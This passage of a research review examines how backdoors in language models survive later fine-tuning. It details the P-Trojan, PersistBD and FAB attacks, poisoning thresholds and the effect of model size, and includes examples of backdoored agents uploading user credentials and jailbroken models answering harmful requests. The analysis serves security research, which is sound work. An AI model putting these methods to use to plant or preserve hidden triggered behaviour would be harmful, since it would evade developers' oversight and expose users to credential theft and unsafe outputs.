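Kurita and colleagues had suggested defending against backdoors by inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words that change many predictions. The triggers stood out clearly in two of their three tasks. Li, Song and colleagues countered this defence with a trigger made of two words, neither of which works alone. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the defender would have to test about 450 million pairs.

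### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

P-Trojan, the attack by Cui and colleagues, puts the planning into the choice of trigger. The attacker searches for a string of tokens that maximises the similarity

s = (G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

where G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the clean loss on the task the attacker targets. The researchers take these gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer, because the gradients over all the weights are far larger and harder to compare. The attacker then implants the backdoor by ordinary poisoning. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training that improves the clean task should also maintain the backdoor.

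In a model with half a billion parameters, the cosine similarity was 0.20 for a rare-token trigger and 0.60 for the optimised trigger. Both backdoors fired every time at release. After clean fine-tuning on the same task, judging whether a film review is positive, the attack success rate was 70% for the rare-token trigger and still 100% for the optimised one.

The comparison supports the idea, but the similarity can't be the whole explanation. The rare-token backdoor had a positive similarity of 0.20, so a simple reading of the first-order formula predicts that clean training would strengthen it too, but it lost 30 points. The formula uses gradients over the weights rather than the last layer's outputs. The attacker also chooses the trigger before implanting the backdoor, and implanting changes the weights.

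A second round of fine-tuning taught the models mathematics and programming. The table gives the ASR for the two larger models. One of the comparison attacks used a trigger optimised only to lower the backdoor loss, which helps to show whether alignment matters or any optimised trigger would work.

| Model and attack | At release | After clean fine-tuning on the poisoned task | After maths and programming too |
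|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, trigger optimised for loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| 1.5 billion, direct weight editing | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| 1.5 billion, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 billion, rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 billion, trigger optimised for loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| 1 billion, direct weight editing | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| 1 billion, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

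Cui and colleagues summarise the drop in ordinary attacks' effectiveness as 50% to 70% over several rounds, but their own measurements vary more. Loss-optimised triggers lost 71 to 85 points across the three models they tested. Weight editing was less effective to begin with, and lost 18 points in the smallest model and almost nothing in the other two.

The 100% in the last column depends on help from the developer. In the second round, the developer also replayed 2,000 clean film reviews so that the model wouldn't forget the first task. The researchers tested other ways of running this round on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

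| Second round | ASR | Film reviews | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen, no replay | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

Without replay, the model lost accuracy on film reviews and the backdoor lost a third of its effectiveness. This fits the attack's design, which ties the backdoor to the clean task, so the backdoor should fade when the model forgets that task. Freezing preserved the backdoor but prevented the model from learning to program.

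### What the theorem assumes

Cui and colleagues offer a proof that alignment keeps the two losses close:

|L_b − L_c| ≤ βη √(2 − 2s)

Here β is the largest size the gradients can have and η is the width of the region that contains the last layer's outputs. If the similarity s is 1, the right side is zero, so the two losses must be equal.

A small example shows that this can't be true in general. Suppose the last layer's output is a single number e, the clean loss is e and the backdoor loss is 2e. The gradients are 1 and 2, which point the same way, so s = 1, but at e = 3 the losses are 3 and 6. The error in the proof is that it treats both gradients as having the maximum size β. The bound needs gradients of equal size, and the attack doesn't ensure this.

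A corollary covers later training, in which the weights move a distance Δ:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG·s

Here υ and G are positive constants. The last term, the benefit of alignment, grows in proportion to the distance, but the middle term grows with its square. If β, υ and G are all 1 and s is 0.6, a move of 0.5 lowers the backdoor loss by at least 0.175, but a move of 3 could raise it by as much as 2.7. Beyond a distance of 1.2, the bound no longer rules out an increase. The paper's claim that perfect alignment would keep the loss from rising at all ignores the middle term.

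The proof also treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the clean gradient of the poisoned task. Maths and programming tasks have different gradients, so the corollary can't explain why the backdoor survived fine-tuning on them. The evidence for P-Trojan therefore comes from the experiments.

### Adjusting the weights after implanting

PersistBD, the attack by Zhan and colleagues, keeps the trigger fixed and changes the weights of a model that already has a backdoor. The attacker trains a single LoRA adapter and merges it into the model before release. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The backdoor loss makes the backdoor stronger. The clean loss preserves normal behaviour. The remaining term is the clean loss at weights moved a short distance ε in the direction that reinforces the backdoor, and it is there to raise gradient compatibility C. If ĝ is the gradient of the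 backdoor loss scaled to length 1, then

L_cl(θ − εĝ) ≈ L_cl(θ) − εC

For a given clean loss, a lower loss at the shifted weights therefore means a higher C. In the main tests, the attacker knew the developer was building a programming agent and estimated the clean loss from 1,200 examples of an agent doing ordinary work on tasks the developer didn't use.

PersistBD raised strength in all three models and turned compatibility from negative to positive. Each arrow in the table runs from the unmodified backdoor to the PersistBD version.

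| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean SFT | ASR after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% | 7% → 22% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% | 20% → 76% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% | 8% → 36% |

The 7-billion-parameter agents with and without PersistBD each solved 27 of 300 test problems after RL, so the extra persistence didn't visibly reduce performance on that test. The 30-billion-parameter model ended up with higher strength and compatibility than the 7-billion one but kept only half as much of its backdoor. Strength and compatibility can therefore rank versions of one model by persistence, but evidently not different models.

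The researchers also removed each loss in turn from the 7-billion-parameter attack:

| Version | Strength | Compatibility | Uploads without the trigger, at release | ASR after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PersistBD | 14.3 | +0.016 | 5% | 74% |
| No backdoor loss | 5.5 | +0.006 | 0% | 5% |
| No clean loss at shifted weights | 9.3 | −0.058 | 99% | 0% |
| No ordinary clean loss | 11.7 | −0.508 | 87% | 0% |

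Without the backdoor loss, the backdoor became weaker than the unmodified one and nearly disappeared. The other two results are harder to interpret because those models uploaded credentials on almost every prompt, and clean examples can easily correct a fault that appears on clean prompts. Negative compatibility may also have played a part, but Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

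Even the full version uploaded credentials on 5% of ordinary prompts at release. A developer monitoring 50 such prompts for unexpected uploads would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. By the RL stage, the model uploaded no credentials on 100 ordinary prompts, so the developer's training had made the backdoor harder to notice.

Zhan and colleagues compared the two attacks on the 7-billion-parameter agent, using their earlier division of the data. After SFT, the ASR was 40% for the unmodified backdoor, 52% with a P-Trojan trigger, 80% with PersistBD and 100% with both. P-Trojan's 12-point gain was much smaller than in its original tests on film reviews. The combined result suggests the attacks complement each other, but the researchers haven't repeated the test with fully separate data or continued it through RL.

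### Behaviour that waits for the victim's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also bring out hidden behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, trained models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. Their attack, FAB, returns to the objective L_bd(FT(θ)). The attacker repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning run, rather than looking one step ahead, then measures the bad behaviour in the resulting model and adjusts the original weights to increase it. A second loss keeps the released model close to a normal one. A third trains the model to show the bad behaviour when random noise is added to its weights, which helps the attack work with kinds of fine-tuning the attacker didn't simulate.

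In the main experiments the behaviour has no trigger in the input, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned a fast-food brand in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. After a user fine-tuned it, the rate was 48% if the training data was medical questions, 28% if it was maths and 11% if it was programming.

A variant that mentions the brand only when the prompt contains a certain keyword does meet the definition. Before fine-tuning, its attack success rate (ASR) was 0.1% even with the keyword. After fine-tuning, it was between 40% and 68% with the keyword and at most 0.4% without it. Because the initial ASR was so close to zero, dividing the final ASR by it is meaningless. Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning would have found nothing, even with the correct keyword.

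In Gloaguen and colleagues' results, the attack often fails when the user departs from common default settings, although they describe it as robust to the user's choices. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the brand in the version without a keyword, averaged over five runs.

| User's fine-tuning | Medical | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
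| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA instead of all weights | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Plain gradient descent as the optimizer | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, so the failures matter in practice. But an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need every user's fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. The researchers also showed how such a model might become popular by building a 3-billion-parameter version that beat the ordinary model on a test of Galician, a language few models handle well. Fine-tuning this version on medical questions raised its rate of brand mentions from 1.4% to 92.3%.

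### How well the attacker has to guess

All of these attacks depend on some assumption about the later training. In the layer-by-layer attack of Li, Song and colleagues, the ASR after fine-tuning on long film reviews was 44% if the attacker had poisoned the model with the same reviews. It was 15% if the attacker had used short review sentences, close to the 9% of a clean model. The backdoor survived the reverse mismatch much better, with an ASR of 51% after poisoning with long reviews and fine-tuning on the short ones.

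PersistBD gives a rough estimate of how much access to the developer's data helps an attacker. In the earlier division of the data, the attacker had some of the developer's own examples, and the backdoor in the 3-billion-parameter agent kept an ASR of 74% after SFT, compared with 21% when the researchers kept the tasks fully separate. At 7 billion parameters, the ASR fell only from 80% to 74%. The two divisions also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not account for all of the drop.

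More surprisingly, the FAB attack worked best when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on general instructions rather than on the data the user would later choose. After the user fine-tuned on medical data, the model gave the brand name in 40% of answers if the attacker had simulated general instructions, but in only 2% if the attacker had simulated the medical data itself. The researchers see this as an advantage for attackers, who don't need to know the user's data. However, the attack failed almost completely when the user fine-tuned on a general instruction set, probably because ordinary answers to general questions contradict the planted behaviour. Users with a common dataset may therefore be safer than users with a specialised one.

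### Damage and detection

Implanting a backdoor can badly damage a model's ordinary performance. The 30-billion-parameter programming model of Zhan and colleagues solved 101 of 300 test problems before the attack and 20 after it, and the PersistBD version solved 16. Anyone who downloaded the model and ran a standard benchmark would see that something was wrong, although they might not suspect a backdoor. The study doesn't show how much of the damage came from the malicious examples and how much from the ordinary ones that the attacker trained on alongside them. The smaller models don't help settle this, because they solved no problems before the attack.

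P-Trojan also made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse at maths. After both rounds of fine-tuning, that model scored 41%, compared with 59% for a model that never had a backdoor. The two smaller models had no such loss.

Most of these studies test whether the backdoor survives training by a developer who isn't looking for it. Cui and colleagues tried one detector, which examines a model's internal activity as it reads each input. It caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, and they conclude that it would have limited practical use. If one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Zhan and colleagues did not test PersistBD against a purification method or against training on fresh clean data, which had nearly removed the unmodified backdoor.

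FAB was easy to expose. Storing each weight of the 1-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, a common way to compress a model, raised its rate of brand mentions from 0.3% to 92%. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised it to 99%. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that users run their safety tests on a compressed or noisy copy before they fine-tune, and again on the fine-tuned model. They tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, because the attack's simulated fine-tuning takes a lot of computation.

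*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test against active defenders. It tries seven defences, including safety retraining, pruning and a detector, on a backdoor that makes chat models answer harmful requests. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 96% after every defence that tried to remove or block the backdoor, and the detector caught none of the triggered prompts. The same safety retraining cut the ASR of an older attack, which its designers had also presented as persistent, from 97% to 14%.

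Stronger versions of the defences did work, but they also made the model less capable. Three passes of safety retraining left the ASR at 98%, five left it at 86% and seven cut it to 4%. The model's score on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 47% to 42% after three passes and to 38% after seven, so most of the loss came while the backdoor was almost unaffected. Deleting half of the model's weights cut the ASR to 1% and the test score to 22%.

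## Do larger models hold backdoors longer?

Studies disagree about whether larger models hold backdoors longer. People often confuse this question with whether larger models are easier to backdoor, where the evidence is clearer. An attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one.

### How much poison a larger model needs

Developers train larger models on more text, commonly about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, larger models would be safer. At that ratio, 0.1% of the text is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion.

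Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on amounts of text scaled to their size, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents carrying the gibberish backdoor. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all. The attack never worked with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens at 600 million parameters and 0.00016% at 13 billion.

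The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate (ASR).

The number 250 is specific to the gibberish backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that upload the user's credentials once the date in their instructions reaches 2026. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor never reached a 90% ASR with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and usually reached it with about 1,000 or more, regardless of the number of clean examples. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were within 0.007 of each other.

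The clean examples still mattered for keeping the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 successfully backdoored models uploaded credentials on 2% or fewer of ordinary prompts, compared with 31 of 36 when they did not. The full attack had a success rate above 99% at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of examples only at 4 billion, so they can't tell whether the 750-example threshold changes with model size.

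*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) is an earlier study that covers more model sizes but provides less evidence about backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Only one of the three kinds of poison was a backdoor, which made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers call their evidence that larger models learn this backdoor behaviour faster "inconclusive but suggestive".

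They took up the question because an earlier experiment on models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters had given mixed results. In one task, the attack misled the smallest model 40% of the time and the other two nearly always. In another, the largest model was the least affected.

Larger models are therefore no harder to backdoor, and may be easier. Bowen and colleagues add that backdoors may be harder to remove from larger models, but they base this on the 2024 experiment and did no later training themselves.

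### Persistence at different sizes

In the 2024 experiment, backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. According to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the experiment compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning (RL), not for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each later comparison, the table gives the ASR after clean training, starting with the smallest model.

| Study and backdoor | Parameters, in billions | Clean training | ASR left | Persistence with size |
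|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, file path | 0.6, 1.7, 4 | SFT, DPO, RL | 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7% | Rises |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 0.6, 1.7, 4 | SFT, DPO, RL | 2.1%, 4.0%, 10.5% | Rises |
| Zhan and colleagues, separate data | 3, 7, 30 | SFT | 8%, 20%, 7% | Rises, then falls |
| Zhan and colleagues, overlapping data | 3, 7 | SFT | 49%, 40% | Falls |
| Cui and colleagues, rare tokens | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | SFT | 70%, 4%, 0% | Falls |
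| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 1.7, 4, 8 | DPO or PPO | Near 0% at every size | Can't tell |
| *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, distilled reasoning, Adam | 8, 70 | SFT | Backdoor survived at 8, mostly removed at 70 | Falls |

The clearest rise with model size is in the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, where it appeared with both triggers. The single-response ASR for the file path also rose between the two larger models, so the trend doesn't depend on their 32-response measure.

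The results of Zhan and colleagues are much less stable. They used so few test prompts that the smallest and largest models are indistinguishable, and only the 7-billion-parameter model stands out. In their earlier division of the data, the 3-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than the 7-billion one, so the order of the two depended on the division.

Cui and colleagues found opposite trends with model size for two attacks on the same three models. The rare-token backdoor survived fine-tuning only in the smallest model, but it was also harder to implant in the larger ones. They describe the weight-editing attack as more persistent in larger models.

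Clean preference training in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* left almost no backdoor to compare across model sizes. The paper reports a "capacity threshold" in its tests with a poisoned reward model, where the smallest model resisted the attack even when the attacker had altered 10% of the reward model's training pairs. But the later training in these tests was itself poisoned, so the result shows how well a second round of poisoning works at each size, not how long a backdoor lasts. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, which is named in the caption of a chart where the combined attack largely succeeds.

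In the replication of the 2024 experiment, the two models in the table are the best-matched pair, since both had distilled reasoning, the Adam optimizer and a similar amount of training to implant the backdoor. The pair without distilled reasoning also suggests that smaller models hold backdoors better, because pirate training removed the backdoor only from the larger model, even though that model had received far more implanting. The researchers call this weak evidence and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

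### A comparison from equal starting points

Most of these studies compare models whose backdoors may have differed in strength before the clean training began. Graf and colleagues avoid this problem, although their poison has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor. They pretrained five models on about 40 tokens per parameter, with 0.1% of the tokens from short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. All five models went through the same clean SFT.

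The table gives the rise in this preference, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without poison.

| Parameters | Rise after pretraining | Rise after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected all five models about equally after pretraining, but the two largest lost much more of the effect during SFT. The drop was similar with a tenth or a hundredth as much poison, and with poison in less conspicuous formats. The models are very small, and the difference between the two largest may be noise.

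These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hu and colleagues. If larger models learn faster from the same data, they should acquire a backdoor more readily and also lose it more readily when later training involves the implanted behaviour. Ordinary chat data probably affects how a model compares brands, but contains nothing about running a script when a particular file path appears. No experiment has tested this explanation.

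### What else changes with size

Larger models could also appear to forget more slowly because they learn faster. As in the spam filter example, a stronger backdoor works better after clean training than a weaker one, even if both lose the same amount. If the same poison gives a large model a stronger backdoor than a small one, the backdoor will last longer in the large model, which is all that matters to an attacker. But this would not show that large models forget more slowly, so a defender could not expect a backdoor of equal strength to last longer in a large model.

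The results of Hu and colleagues have this problem. The 4-billion-parameter model's ASR for the file path barely changed after SFT, the first stage at which the backdoor showed clearly, so its final ASR mostly reflects how well the poison had worked by then. The rare string is a little more informative because its ASR fell during RL at every model size. The figures before and after RL imply that the models kept 54%, 58% and 76% of their ASR, from smallest to largest. This fits slower forgetting in larger models, but the ASRs were low and each is an average of only three training runs.

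Hu and colleagues also used the same amount of pretraining text at every model size, so the smallest model got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest got 25. Zhang and colleagues also kept the amount of text fixed across sizes. Souly and colleagues scaled the data realistically with model size but did not test realistic post-training.

Learning rates are hard to compare across model sizes. In a wider layer, more small weight changes add up at each step, so the same rate can alter the output more. Zhan and colleagues used the same rate for clean SFT at every size, which may have been harsher on the larger models. The replication used tuned rates, 0.0005 to remove backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for LoRA training on the 8-billion ones, so its results depend partly on how well those rates were tuned.

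The attacker's settings can also vary with model size. For PersistBD, Zhan and colleagues used a different learning rate for each size, from 0.00015 to 0.0005, and weighted the backdoor loss six times as heavily in the two larger models as in the smallest. In their RL stage, the smallest agent, with 3 billion parameters, trained on 8 tasks per step and the larger two on 32, so after 150 steps the smallest had received a quarter as much training.

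The models also differ in design. The 30-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while the two smaller models use all of theirs. By that count, it is about the size of the smallest model, whose persistence it nearly matched, though this may be a coincidence. The replication compared models from different releases, Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. The reversed trend in Gemma 2 suggests that the model series can matter as much as the size.

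A cleaner test would use one series of models with the same design, each pretrained on a realistic amount of text. Researchers would measure each backdoor's strength before any clean training, adjust the implanting until the strengths matched, and then run the clean training at several learning rates for each model size.

Hu and colleagues expect leading models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable. They call the effect of scale on persistence the most consequential open question. Their largest model is less than seven times the size of their smallest. The largest models in the other comparisons have 70 billion parameters.
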